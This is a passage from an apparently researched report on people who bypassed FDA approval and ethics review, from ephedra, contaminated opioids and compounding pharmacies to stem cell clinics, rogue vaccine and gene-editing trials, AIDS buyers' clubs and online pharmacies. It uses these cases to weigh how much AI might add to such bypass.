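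In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher, died of heatstroke after taking ephedra, and the medical examiner said the supplement had contributed. The FDA's ban on ephedra took effect in April 2004, its first ban of a supplement ingredient under the 1994 law. In 2005 a manufacturer persuaded a federal court in Utah to strike down the ban for low doses. An appeals court restored it the next year, by which time the effort to remove this one ingredient had taken about a decade.

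### The contaminated opioid of 1982

In July 1982, doctors in San Jose, California, examined a 42-year-old man who was conscious but could hardly move or speak. He appeared to have advanced Parkinson's disease, which is rare at that age and normally takes years to develop. William Langston, the neurologist in charge, learned of other young patients in the area with the same symptoms. All of them had injected a new "synthetic heroin".

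Besides the FDA's approval rules, the main legal barrier to a street opioid was the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, under which the government lists forbidden drugs by name. An underground chemist could avoid the list by making a designer drug, an unlisted substance with effects similar to those of a listed one. The opioid in this case imitated a prescription painkiller, and at the time prosecutors could not charge anyone under the Act merely for selling it.

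The seller needed a chemist, equipment, raw materials, and a way to reach heroin users. This cost far less than developing a medicine. But the chemist was careless, and a toxic by-product called MPTP contaminated the drug. Nobody tested the batch before selling it, and the buyers could not test it themselves.

MPTP destroys the brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement. Langston's group described seven people with severe, permanent parkinsonism, the stiffness, tremor and slowness seen in Parkinson's disease. Standard Parkinson's medication allowed them to move again but soon caused serious side effects. Other users had milder signs. In 1976, a graduate student in Maryland had injured himself in the same way with a drug he made for his own use. Doctors published his case in 1979, but the report did not reach the people making or buying the drug in California.

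The outbreak ended when Langston and local officials warned the public and the contaminated drug disappeared from sale. The Drug Enforcement Administration used new emergency powers to ban the intended opioid in 1985, and in 1986 Congress extended the law to unlisted drugs that closely resemble banned ones.

### The New England Compounding Center

The exemption for compounding is meant for patients whom no approved product suits, such as someone allergic to an ingredient, and it requires a prescription for each patient. Kauffman and colleagues explain that state pharmacy boards are mainly responsible for inspections. The New England Compounding Center, a licensed pharmacy in Framingham, Massachusetts, used this arrangement to operate as a drug manufacturer. It made injections in bulk and shipped them to clinics across the country.

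To make the sales look like ordinary compounding, the company needed a patient's name for each dose. Federal prosecutors later showed that staff had accepted or invented names, including those of celebrities such as Michael Jackson and Diana Ross. Years earlier, in a 2006 warning letter, the FDA had described reports that the company told doctors' offices they could put a staff member's name on a prescription.

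The company already had pharmacists, sterile rooms and customers, so the false prescriptions cost it almost nothing. It saved money by avoiding the FDA's manufacturing standards and neglecting even the precautions that pharmacies must take. Prosecutors described expired ingredients, inadequate sterilisation and shipments sent before test results came back.

In September 2012 a doctor in Tennessee reported a patient with fungal meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, after a steroid injection for back pain. Investigators traced the infection to three contaminated lots of the steroid from the company. More than 17,000 vials had gone to 76 clinics and hospitals in 23 states, and about 13,500 people might have received the drug. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) eventually counted 753 cases in 20 states, including meningitis and infections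 of the spine and joints, and 64 deaths. More of the infected patients died in the years after the CDC stopped counting, and prosecutors later put the deaths at more than 100.

The company recalled its products, closed and went bankrupt. Juries convicted its co-owner, Barry Cadden, and its supervising pharmacist, Glenn Chin, of racketeering and fraud but not of second-degree murder. After appeals, a judge sentenced Cadden to 14 and a half years in prison and Chin to 10 and a half. In 2013 Congress responded with a law on large-scale compounding.

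Patients had no reason to suspect that the seller had bypassed drug approval. Each received an approved kind of treatment from a licensed doctor, who had bought the drug from a licensed pharmacy. The clinics relied on someone else to check the factory, but nobody had done so effectively.

### Stem cell clinics

Clinics that sell unproven stem cell treatments also depend on medical licences, but their main argument is that they don't sell a drug. A typical clinic takes fat from a patient by liposuction, processes it to concentrate certain cells and injects the result into, say, an arthritic knee.

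The FDA sorts products made from human cells into three tiers. Products in the top tier need premarket approval like any other drug. Those in the middle tier, which clinics have altered only minimally, must meet rules against spreading infection. The bottom tier, which the agency does not regulate, covers tissues that a surgeon removes from a patient and puts back in the same operation. The clinics claimed that their same-day treatments belonged in the bottom tier, and argued more generally that they were practising medicine, which the states regulate.

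The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. California Stem Cell Treatment Ctr* (2024) describes two doctors who ran clinics in Beverly Hills and Rancho Mirage. They advertised stem cell treatments for dozens of conditions, including Alzheimer's disease, cancer and multiple sclerosis, and called their work "patient-funded investigational research". They had treated thousands of people. One treatment typically cost $8,900 and a set of twelve cost $41,500, and insurance covered neither. The doctors also provided a treatment protocol to a network of other doctors, who paid about $30,000 for the machine that isolated the cells. At $8,900 per treatment, a new affiliate would take in more than the cost of the machine from its first four patients.

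With ready-made businesses available, clinics spread quickly. Leigh Turner and Paul Knoepfler, who search for clinics' advertising online, found 351 businesses with 570 clinics in 2016. Turner counted 1,480 businesses with 2,754 clinics in 2021. By January 2026 there were more than 3,000 clinics, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Lawmaker Pushes ‘Stem Cell Freedom Act,’ Challenging FDA* (2026), which cites Turner. Some of the early growth may reflect better searching, and the number of patients each clinic treats can't be determined from its advertising.

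The best-known injuries happened in Florida. In 2017 the eye specialist Ajay Kuriyan and colleagues described three women, aged 72 to 88, who had each paid $5,000 for injections of cells from their own fat to treat macular degeneration, which damages central vision. The clinic injected both of each woman's eyes on the same day. A careful trial would have treated one eye first, so that a bad reaction could not blind a patient in both. Before the injections, the women's vision ranged from 20/30, which is nearly normal, to 20/200. A year later it ranged from 20/200, the American threshold for legal blindness, to no perception of light. At least one of them believed she was taking part in a clinical trial, because the company had listed a study on the government's public register, which accepts listings without approving the research.

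Wider counts of harm are poor. *Regulatory and policy tools to address unproven stem cell interventions in Canada* (Caulfield and Murdoch, 2019) cites a 2018 review that found 35 cases of complications or death, using only news stories and scientific papers. Clinics have little reason to report more cases. When the FDA inspected the California clinics in 2017, it found they had not properly documented the bad reactions linked to their treatments.

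The FDA sued the California clinics and a Florida company, US Stem Cell, in 2018. The Florida court quickly ruled that the company had sold an adulterated and misbranded drug (Science 2.0, *US Stem Cell Clinic LLC Guilty Of Selling Adulterated Stem Cell Drug*, 2019), and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2021. The California judge accepted the clinics' arguments after a seven-day trial, so a procedure that was illegal in Florida was lawful in California.

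The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in September 2024. It held that the cell mixture was a drug because the law defines drugs to include any article intended to treat disease or affect the body, and the clinics advertised it for those purposes. The exemption for same-day surgery was a harder question. It covers tissue that a surgeon removes and then implants, and the court had to decide whether fat implanted as a concentrate of cells is still the same tissue. Two judges concluded from the structure of the rules that it is not. The third found the wording genuinely ambiguous and sided with the FDA only because courts owe some deference to an agency's reasonable reading of its own rules. The clinics had found a real weakness in the text, which took six years of litigation to close.

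In October 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the clinics' appeal (SCOTUSblog, *California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc. v. United States*, 2025). Knoepfler estimates in the blog post *FDA secures major win as SCOTUS lets stem cell clinic ruling stand* (2025) that as many as 300 firms had been selling injections of this kind. Knoepfler also thinks the clinics would have had some chance of winning if the Court had taken the case.

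The clinics' supporters had already turned to state legislatures, as laetrile's supporters had. Nevada and Utah passed laws permitting stem cell therapies without FDA approval, and Florida did the same in 2025 (Verter, *Florida Stem Cell Law Flaunts the FDA*, 2025). Florida's law covers orthopaedic conditions, wound care and pain (Florida Senate, *CS/CS/SB 1768 — Stem Cell Therapy*, 2025). The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 31, Senate* (2026) allows doctors to use a patient's own mesenchymal stem cells, the type usually taken from fat or bone marrow. Tennessee followed in May 2026 with a law that covers any unapproved stem cell therapy within a doctor's scope of practice (BillTrack50, 2026).

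Federal law overrides these statutes, so the treatments remain illegal, but states can protect the licences of doctors who provide them. Wyoming's bill barred the state medical board from acting against a doctor's licence solely because the doctor recommended or performed the therapy, as long as the doctor met medical standards of care. Some of the laetrile laws offered similar protection. Wyoming's bill also mentioned approval by an ethics review board, but Knoepfler points out in *Wyoming stem cell bill is latest risky, anti-FDA state legislation* (2026) that some boards are willing to approve whatever stem cell clinics do.

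Verter expected that the FDA would probably not challenge Florida's law in the foreseeable future. The agency still enforces its rules in some cases. FDA's *R3 Medical Companies* (2026), a warning letter dated August 14, told an Arizona business that its umbilical cord products were unapproved drugs and that it had broken manufacturing rules. But that business supplied products made from donors' tissue, and a few warnings to suppliers will do little to discourage thousands of clinics that use patients' own cells.

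### What the sellers lacked, and what the cases leave out

Of the five sellers, only the opioid maker was limited mainly by know-how, and that seller's lack of it left buyers disabled. Laetrile was cheap to make and easy to explain, but its promoters were short of doctors willing to prescribe it or sign affidavits, so they wanted laws to protect medical licences. Stem cell clinics also need doctors, because anyone can buy the machine and the protocol but only a licensed doctor can lawfully perform the procedure. The New England Compounding Center depended on its pharmacy licence, because clinics would not have ordered from it without one. Ephedra sellers needed permission to trade openly, because a mass-market product has to be sold in ordinary shops.

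If these cases are typical, easier access to know-how alone would not have helped most of the sellers much. AI might have helped more with the tasks surrounding the scarce input, such as drafting 50 versions of a model bill or replacing fake patient names like "Michael Jackson" with plausible ones. But five cases are a small sample, and they leave out people who gave up because the paperwork was too hard, who are the people AI would help most.

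Case histories show how sellers bypass approval and how badly that can end, but they are poor evidence of how often it causes harm, because these cases became famous through injuries, lawsuits or political fights. A patient who takes an unapproved treatment and feels no worse leaves no record. The count of two known deaths among 70,000 laetrile users makes the drug look fairly safe only because it leaves out the harm to people who gave up effective treatment for it. The 35 stem cell injuries can't be converted into a rate, because there is no reliable count of the patients treated.

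The meningitis outbreak is the exception, because clinics had records of who received the injections and investigators could work out that about one exposed patient in 18 became ill. That figure is the risk from three contaminated lots, and it is little guide to the risk from compounded medicines in general. To estimate the general risk, researchers need to compare ordinary users of compounded and approved products. Kauffman and colleagues describe one such study of hormone treatment for menopause, which followed 384 women with compounded pellets under the skin and 155 using approved products. Side effects occurred in 57.6% of the women with pellets and 14.8% of those using approved products. The women were not assigned to their treatments at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but no outbreak or court case would have revealed most of those side effects.

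## Case histories: researchers and patients who avoided review

Some people bypass review without selling anything. A researcher may want to test an idea sooner than the rules allow, and a patient may be dying. Both tend to avoid the FDA's check before a first human trial and the ethics board's review.

### A herpes vaccine in hotel rooms

In 2011 William Halford, a herpes researcher at Southern Illinois University, learned that he had cancer. He was developing a vaccine from a live, weakened herpes virus, and he thought that testing it under FDA oversight would take years he might not have. KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched ‘Rogue’ Trial* reports that he injected himself more than two dozen times and decided that the vaccine was safe. He did not have herpes, so the experiment showed little about the vaccine's effects on people who did.

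In 2013 Halford, who was not a medical doctor, injected at least eight patients in two hotels near the campus, according to Precision Vaccinations' *Herpes Vaccine Researcher Used Hotel Rooms To Experiment on People*. Axios' *Vaccine researcher dodged medical regulations, conducted trials in hotels* reports that he told the patients to keep the experiment secret and wrote that too much publicity would be "suicide".

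In 2015 Halford and a filmmaker, Agustín Fernández, founded a company called Rational Vaccines, and the next year they flew 20 American and British patients to the Caribbean island of St Kitts. Halford gave the injections in a house, with no ethics board overseeing the trial. The consent forms stated openly that he was flouting FDA rules. The trial does not appear to have followed local rules either. St Kitts expects an ethics committee to vet medical research, as Scientific American reported, and its government said nobody had told it about the trial.

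KFF Health News interviewed five of the 20 participants. A web developer in his 20s had tiredness, ringing in the ears, poor balance and slurred speech after one dose, and said the symptoms had never gone away. A woman in her 40s described numbness and then a 30-day outbreak of herpes. Halford blamed a cold in the first case and suggested a mosquito-borne virus in the second. A third participant had severe stomach pain after his injections. He said Halford told him only after this that another version of the virus had entered the guts of mice and killed them. But a fourth believed the vaccine had made his outbreaks milder, and did not regret taking part.

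Nobody can tell which of these effects the vaccine caused, because the trial had no comparison group. Halford also stopped sending questionnaires to two participants, who said he had dropped them from the trial, although the consent form promised a year of follow-up. The company still announced a "stunning reduction in herpes symptoms". Its results covered 17 patients, according to Caribbean News Service. A journal rejected Halford's paper in December 2016, and one reviewer wrote that the data demonstrated neither safety nor effectiveness.

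Halford died in June 2017, two months after a company owned by the investor Peter Thiel pledged money for the vaccine. The FDA said that it had no authority over foreign trials that do not seek its approval. It does have authority over injections given in the United States, where Halford had injected people in 2013 and again, as boosters, after the St Kitts trial. Three recipients sued Rational Vaccines in March 2018 (Offord, *Recipients of experimental herpes vaccine file lawsuit*).

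### Embryos edited behind a forged certificate

Halford mostly went without an ethics board, whereas He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, faked a board's approval. He Jiankui wanted to produce babies immune to HIV by altering CCR5, the gene for a protein the virus uses to enter cells. A change made in an embryo can pass to all later generations. The couples he recruited each had an HIV-positive man and an HIV-negative woman. Fertility clinics can already wash the sperm to keep such a father from infecting the child, so the editing offered these children little benefit and carried an unknown risk.

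The project began in June 2016. Investigators in Guangdong province concluded that the scientist had raised his own funds and deliberately dodged supervision, according to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019). He recruited eight couples with a forged ethics certificate. He also substituted blood test results to get around other rules, according to a notice from China's National Health Commission (NHC, 2019). Chinese clinics were not allowed to give fertility treatment to people with HIV.

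The doctors did not know that the embryos they implanted had been edited, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*. The couples, who received free fertility treatment for taking part, may have known little more. A press digest, KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*, relays the court's finding that the team had concealed the true nature of the procedures from both patients and doctors.

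He Jiankui himself announced the birth of gene-edited twin girls in November 2018, apparently expecting praise. No regulator had uncovered the scheme. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that he received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The court also confirmed the birth of a third child, to a second mother.

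Little is known about the children. Guangdong officials promised medical observation and regular visits. The scientist has said since his release that all three are healthy, but no outside doctor has published an examination of them. Geneticists who studied the data he presented in 2018 found that the twins' edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, so the girls may not be resistant to the virus.

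### The AIDS buyers' clubs

Halford and He Jiankui put other people at risk, but in the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, patients themselves led the effort to get around review. No approved drug acted against HIV until the FDA approved AZT in March 1987. Patients formed buyers' clubs, which supplied members with unapproved remedies. Grinnell College's *Managing Your Own Survival* describes clubs in Dallas, Fort Lauderdale, New York, San Francisco and other cities, each with thousands of members. Most followed a code that required them to sell at the lowest possible cost. In POZ's *Take Two*, a man who visited a New York club in 1986 remembers dozens of people queuing for egg lipids from Israel and German enzyme pills. He writes that the remedies did not work but that nothing else was available.

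In 1988, the FDA's commissioner announced a policy of tolerating personal imports. It covered patients with any illness, not only AIDS, but they had to name an American doctor who would supervise the treatment. Edgar and Rothman (1990), in *New Rules for New Drugs*, call the policy the FDA's greatest concession to consumers and contrast it with the agency's earlier efforts to keep laetrile out of the country.

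The clubs soon stretched the policy. One group worked with lawyers to design a network of overseas doctors and suppliers that would import drugs for many patients at once. An FDA spokesman objected that the policy was "for individuals, not organizations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Network Set to Import AIDS Drugs That Are Not Approved by FDA*, but the agency appeared willing to wait.

Buyers club members had no way to check what they were buying. When the FDA tested the clubs' copies of the antiviral drug ddC, it found capsules that were dangerously strong or weak. The Pink Sheet's *AIDS buyers clubs* reported that the agency told the clubs it had inspected to stop shipping the drug. The Los Angeles Times' *Bootleg AIDS Drug Draws FDA Warning* reported that it did not intend to close them. The FDA was in effect doing quality control for an illegal market it had decided to tolerate.

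### The unofficial trial of Compound Q

Compound Q, or trichosanthin, a protein from the root of a Chinese cucumber plant, killed HIV-infected cells in the laboratory. Patients started "injecting themselves in their kitchens", the San Francisco immunologist Alan Levin told Time (*Guerrilla Drug Trials*). Martin Delaney, who ran the AIDS information group Project Inform, wanted doctors to supervise the injections and record what happened. An importer shipped 400 doses from China, and a group of doctors adapted the plan of an FDA trial for a similar drug.

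FRONTLINE's *The Trial of Compound Q*, the transcript of a January 1990 television report, follows the first three patients, all of whom were very ill. In May 1989 Delaney handed them the drug outside the doctor's office, because the law did not let the doctor supply it. Levin said the treatment was not safe and that the odds were "very good" that someone would die of it.

That same month, San Francisco General Hospital began an official trial of a purified version. Its doctors started with very low doses and planned to raise them gradually, while Levin's patients received several times as much from the start. After the second infusion, Tandy Belew became severely confused and Norman Watkins developed a high fever. Levin wanted to cancel further infusions, but Delaney said that the blood tests showed no harm and that the patients should decide for themselves. Levin said he could see "the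 evidence of harm walking through the door". Belew and Watkins stopped taking the drug, and the trial continued with healthier patients.

In late June the third man, Ron Fischer, died of lung cancer. Another patient, 45-year-old Robert Parr, fell into a coma after taking the drug, began to recover, then vomited in his sleep and suffocated. One of the trial's doctors gave this account in the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Probes Underground Testing of AIDS Drug* and said the researchers did not consider the death a side effect. San Francisco's medical examiner attributed the death to AIDS and declined to perform an autopsy. A participant in New York also died, and Time described the causes as undetermined. Watkins died later in the year, and FRONTLINE reported that Compound Q may have contributed. Belew recovered and was taking the drug again by December.

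The trial's results appeared in a medical journal as *A phase I/II study of trichosanthin treatment of HIV disease* (1990). Of 51 patients, six had changes in mental state that the researchers attributed to the drug. Two of the six went into a coma, and one died from the after-effects. Blood levels of an HIV protein fell in ten of 18 patients who began with raised levels.

### How the FDA responded

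The FDA heard about the trial early on and did nothing to stop it. After the deaths became public, it opened an investigation, and in August 1989 it asked Project Inform to halt further study until it had an approved application. In its letter, the agency called the trial illegal but closed by saying it looked forward to working with Delaney. The FDA later approved a Project Inform trial of the purified drug, according to the Pink Sheet's *Genelabs GLQ223 Will Be Used in Community-Based AIDS Trial*.

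The FDA had already begun to loosen its rules under pressure from activists. Its 1987 expanded access rules let companies supply, and even sell, an experimental drug that "may be effective". In October 1988, eight days after protesters symbolically took over its headquarters, the agency issued rules that let it approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after phase 2 trials. Grossman (2015) traces this sequence in *The FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient in Twenty-First Century*.

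Parallel track went further by letting AIDS patients who could not join a trial, and had no satisfactory alternative, take a drug while the trial was still running. The first drug to reach patients this way was ddI, a relative of AZT, and more than 21,000 people enrolled to receive it between 1989 and 1991, according to FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval of New Therapies Related to HIV/AIDS*.

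In December 1992 the FDA also formalised accelerated approval. The rule lets a company get a drug approved by showing that it changes a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further studies to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if those studies fail. In 1997 Congress wrote much of the rule into law.

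Edgar and Rothman worried that patients who could get a drug without joining a trial would have no reason to risk receiving a placebo. They also doubted that the FDA would dare to withdraw a drug that doctors liked. Some activists came to share the concern about evidence. Treatment Action Group, an organisation founded by AIDS activists, recalls in *TAG at 20* that for most of the early 1990s the science of HIV treatment seemed to be going backwards, and notes that the FDA had approved ddI based on a small rise in immune cells.

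Faster approval became more valuable once better drugs existed. In March 1996 the FDA approved indinavir, one of the drugs that made combination treatment for HIV effective, after six weeks. Activism sped up approvals by two years or more, according to *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, a history of American HIV policy. If so, many people with HIV lived long enough to receive a treatment that would otherwise have come too late for them.

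### Home gene therapy in 2017

By 2017 people with no serious illness were also experimenting on themselves. Josiah Zayner, whose company The Odin sold biology kits to amateurs, injected himself at a conference in California with material meant to edit his genes. The company also sold DNA for switching off a gene that limits muscle growth, and its website warned that the product was not for injection or direct human use. Zayner told MIT Technology Review that he didn't "really have a problem with" customers using the DNA on themselves (*Biohackers Disregard FDA Warning on DIY Gene Therapy*, 2017).

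In October 2017 Tristan Roberts, who had HIV, injected himself live on Facebook with a ready-made preparation from a start-up called Ascendance Biomedical. He hoped it would make his body produce antibodies against the virus, but later tests did not show the drop in viral load he had hoped for. Ascendance's chief executive, Aaron Traywick, argued that the experiment was legal because the company had not charged for the product and had provided it only for research.

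On November 21 the FDA warned that selling gene therapies for self-administration, or kits to make them, was against the law. Both companies said they would carry on. Guerrini, Sherkow and Zettler explain in *Finding a Regulatory Balance for Genetic Biohacking* why the companies' legal arguments were weak. Whether a product is a drug depends on its intended use, which the FDA can infer from any relevant evidence, including past statements. The law also covers products that are given away, because it applies to anything distributed across state lines.

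But the FDA's authority does not cover kits intended only for altering bacteria, or instructions from people unconnected with the seller, such as one group's guide to building an adrenaline injector at home. The agency can therefore act against the supplier of a vial, but usually not against someone who only explains how to make its contents. Experts told MIT Technology Review that amateur gene therapies would probably be too weak to do much, though they might provoke an immune reaction. The Odin's customers would also have had to multiply and purify the DNA and get it into their cells, which most of them could not do.

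### Who took the risk, and who agreed to it

Roberts and Zayner mainly endangered themselves. Members of the buyers' clubs also chose their own risks, although they often lacked the information to judge them. He Jiankui's experiment, however, imposed a permanent risk on three children who had no say in it, and on any children they may have.

Halford's trial and the Compound Q trial are harder to distinguish. In both, desperate adults knowingly joined an experiment that the FDA had not reviewed. George Annas, a professor of health law, argued at the time that nobody could give informed consent to the Compound Q trial, because there were no early safety studies to identify the risks. This seems too strict, since a dying person can understand that a risk is unknown and accept it. The official trial's first patients also faced unknown risks, though at much lower doses. If the man with stomach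 pain is right that Halford knew about the dead mice and told him only after the injections, Halford's participants were in a worse position. Part of an ethics board's job is to check what a consent form leaves out.

Only the AIDS activists substantially changed the rules in their own favour. They were numerous, organised and broke the rules in public, so officials had to respond. After Halford's secret experiments, his university found "serious noncompliance", but experts expected few further consequences. KFF Health News' *Unregulated Herpes Experiments Expose ‘Black Hole’ Of Accountability* reports that the federal office that protects research participants issued more than 100 public findings in 2002 but only one in 2017, and that its compliance staff had shrunk from six people in 2008 to two. After the gene therapy videos, California required sellers of gene therapy kits to state that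 the kits are not for self-administration, but The Odin's website already carried a similar warning.

China tightened its rules after the He Jiankui case and in 2021 made implanting edited human embryos a specific crime, but failures still occurred in other gene-editing research. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl died of a severe immune reaction days after an experimental treatment in a Shanghai hospital, according to The Straits Times' *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire* (2026). The condition being treated was not life-threatening, according to an investigation described in CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (November 2026). Her parents had paid more than $800,000 and reportedly did not receive a full account of the risks, and the related published research did not mention her death, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese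 university investigating girl's death in gene-editing trial* (2026). Forging a certificate is one way to defeat ethics review, but a trial can also go wrong when the people running it control what families and other scientists learn. Undercover tests have examined a further weakness, how carefully real ethics boards read what they receive.

### Whether patients should go first

Patients who bypass review have a much better case than Halford or He Jiankui. In 1989 AIDS was killing about 100 Americans a day. A patient with months to live would probably die before a good drug delayed by a year arrived, and has comparatively little to lose by trying a bad one. The playwright and activist Larry Kramer called the official system "murderously slow", and supporters of right-to-try laws later made much the same argument.

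Patients were also going to take Compound Q whatever the FDA decided. Without Levin's trial, more of them would have injected it in kitchens rather than joined a careful official trial, with nobody on hand to treat a coma or record what happened. Paul Volberding, who ran the official trial, still thought the unofficial one was a bad idea, but he conceded that researchers had to make sure they were not slowing things down themselves. Guerrini and colleagues found that families affected by genetic diseases similarly contact biohackers for help. In Scientific American's *The Rise of Citizen Bioscience*, the policy researcher Eleonore Pauwels argues that regulators should help such people experiment safely, because a crackdown could drive them underground.

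The main objection is that uncontrolled use harms future patients by leaving drugs' benefits and side effects unknown. Jere Goyan, a former FDA commissioner, told Time that if people took drugs "willy-nilly around the country", valuable information would be lost. A buyers' club with thousands of members could have watched for benefits and side effects on a large scale. But its members took different remedies of varying strength, often several at once, and none were assigned to go untreated, so there was no way to know why a member improved.

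Compound Q was a favourable test of patient-led research, because doctors followed a protocol and published the results. The unofficial trial produced an important safety finding when it recorded six drug-related mental reactions in 51 patients. *The safety and pharmacokinetics of GLQ223 in subjects with AIDS* (Kahn, Kaplan and colleagues, 1990) reported one severe neurological reaction among the 18 patients in the official trial. The unofficial trial also announced early results within months, but both papers came out in the same journal issue, and neither could show whether the drug helped patients live longer or stay well. The unofficial trial's encouraging blood tests had no control group, and the official trial saw no consistent or lasting change.

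In 1993, a randomised trial of 148 patients found that the purified drug reduced the amount of virus in the blood more than AZT did but did not significantly slow the disease, BioWorld reported. The patients who had taken the drug in 1989 could not have learned this from their own blood tests, however carefully their doctors recorded them.

The objection has much less force when a drug has already been through proper trials. In the 2010s, hepatitis C patients formed buyers' clubs to import cheaper versions of new drugs that cure most patients. *Treatment advocate tactics to expand access to antiviral therapy* describes how reputable clubs helped patients import the drugs legally for personal use, and reports that governments in countries where the clubs worked well, including Australia and Italy, quickly negotiated better prices. Trials had already shown that the drugs worked, but patients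 still had to trust that the imported pills were genuine.

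## Audits, test purchases and injury reports: how much bypass already happens

To tell whether AI makes bypass more common, researchers need to know how much of it happened without AI. Case histories can't show how common bypass is, but audits, market samples and injury reports give partial answers, each with its own bias.

In an undercover test, an investigator poses as an applicant or customer to see whether the gatekeeper refuses. The result shows how a gatekeeper treats one kind of request, but not how many people make such requests. It also depends on which gatekeepers the investigator approaches. In a market sample, researchers collect websites or products and check them against the law or the label. They can count only what they find, and they often can't tell how much each seller sells. Injury surveillance collects reports of harm from patients, doctors and companies. As with ephedra,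 such reports can't show how risky a product is, and many injuries go unreported.

### A fake study for real ethics boards

In 2008, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, invented a medical device to test ethics review boards. The device was supposed to help women heal after surgery, and it matched several of the FDA's published examples of devices that pose a significant risk. They wrote a study plan from information on the internet, left parts of it vague, and forged a CV and medical licence for a fictitious researcher. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how three independent boards responded.

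One board unanimously approved the study after minor edits and described the plan in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had cleared the device for sale. Nobody on the board checked the FDA's public database, which had no record of the clearance. ProPublica identified the board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company.

The other two boards read the plan more carefully. One noticed a mention of animal tests and asked for the results, and an employee there called the plan "junk". The other asked to see the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and one of its members said the plan was the riskiest thing the board had ever seen.

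The GAO picked boards that asked for little initial paperwork, so the result does not mean that a third of all boards would have approved the study. But a dishonest sponsor would choose boards in much the same way and would need only one approval.

The investigators gave up on the two careful boards because they lacked the technical expertise to answer the boards' questions. All their contact with the boards was by email or fax, and Kutz notes that a phone call, a meeting or a site visit would have exposed them. An AI system that could invent consistent animal results and a plausible diagram might have got them past the written questions, but an inspector who visited would still have found no clinic.

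The GAO also set up a fake ethics board, which used a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked the board to approve a new clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five other companies enquired. The investigators registered the board with the Department of Health and Human Services through an online form. The department then approved the fictitious device company's application for the status it needed to seek federal research money, even though the application named the fake board as its reviewer. Officials said they did not check whether such applications were factual. The law required them to consider whether the boards were adequate, but the head of the responsible office said this would take more staff.

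### Pharmacies that ask for no prescription

The FDA was already buying drugs undercover from websites around 2000. *Cyberpharmacies and the role of the US Food And Drug Administration* (Henney, 2001) reports that the agency's investigators had identified about 326 sites selling drugs. Some replaced a doctor's examination with an online questionnaire. One operator claimed that two doctors reviewed the answers, but both told the authorities in their country that they were not involved.

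By 2013 the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy had reviewed about 10,000 websites and found that 97% did not meet pharmacy laws and practice standards. Of those, 86% did not require a valid prescription (Mackey and Liang, 2013, *Pharmaceutical digital marketing and governance*). But these are percentages of websites, not sales. Henney had found that most drug-selling sites were clusters of linked sites, so one illegal seller could be counted many times and a lawful pharmacy with millions of customers only once.

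Buyers are not good at spotting unsafe online pharmacies. For *Dirt Cheap and Without Prescription* (2010), Ivanitskaya, Brookins-Fisher and colleagues built two mock pharmacy sites with nearly all of the FDA's published warning signs and none of its signs of safety. They told 1,914 American students that a local pharmacy charged $165 for a month's supply of an invented drug. One mock site charged $37.99, and half the students who reviewed it rated it above the midpoint of the scale as a place to buy. The other charged $57.60, and 37% of the students who reviewed it rated it above the midpoint. The students were not spending their own money, so they may have looked less closely than real customers would, but a sick person who cannot afford $165 has more reason to ignore the warning signs.

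For *Safety and Risk Assessment of No-Prescription Online Semaglutide Purchases*, researchers searched Google and Bing in July 2023 for sites selling semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, without a prescription, then ordered from some of them and tested what arrived. *Multifactor Quality and Safety Analysis of Semaglutide Products Sold by Online Sellers* reports that purchased vials were sterile and had not degraded much, but that some sellers never delivered anything. *What's Actually in the Vial*, from the unofficial consumer website Know Your Vial, is a weaker source. It describes laboratory tests from 2024 that found bacterial toxins in every sample of semaglutide from online sellers and put its purity at 7.7% to 14.37%, against a claimed 99%. These results do not necessarily conflict, because a sterility test detects live microbes, and a vial can pass it while containing toxins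 from dead ones or very little of the drug.

A genuine drug can also harm people who take it without a doctor's advice. Cicero and Ellis (2012), in *Health Outcomes in Patients Using No-Prescription Online Pharmacies to Purchase Prescription Drugs*, studied tramadol, an opioid painkiller that can cause seizures. In an earlier test purchase, they had filled in a brief questionnaire and received the real drug within 24 hours. They recruited users through search advertisements and compared 96 people who had bought tramadol online without a prescription from their own doctor with 349 who had a prescription. Seven of the online buyers (7%) and none of the prescription users reported seizures.

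The online buyers also took more of the drug. About 45% used it at least five times a week, compared with 12% of prescription users, and 37% took it at least partly to get high, compared with 2%. Cicero and Ellis think the most logical explanation for the seizures is that these buyers had no doctor to monitor the dose and check for other medicines that raise the risk. That is plausible, since limiting heavy use is part of a prescriber's job. But some of these buyers would probably have misused the drug even with a doctor, so the study can't show how many seizures a prescriber would have prevented.

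### Prescriptions by questionnaire

Many online sellers now employ licensed prescribers, but their formal approval may involve very little checking. Between August and December 2025, Ashwin Chetty and colleagues at Yale used a single simulated patient to test 49 websites that offer GLP-1 drugs, the class of weight-loss medicines that includes semaglutide and tirzepatide. HealthDay (2026) reports that 45 sites prescribed the drug and 34 mailed it. Only 13 required a video visit, and three required a phone call.

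STOP Obesity Alliance's *The Online GLP-1 Marketplace* (2026) found that almost all the sites asked about weight, medical conditions and other medicines, but only about a third asked for measurements such as blood pressure or blood sugar. Almost 90% asked for payment details before prescribing. When a clinician did speak to the patient, the median conversation lasted nine minutes. One prescription arrived in under five minutes. According to HCPLive (2026), one site refused to prescribe because its data showed the patient already had a prescription elsewhere, then issued a prescription when the patient asked for a refund.

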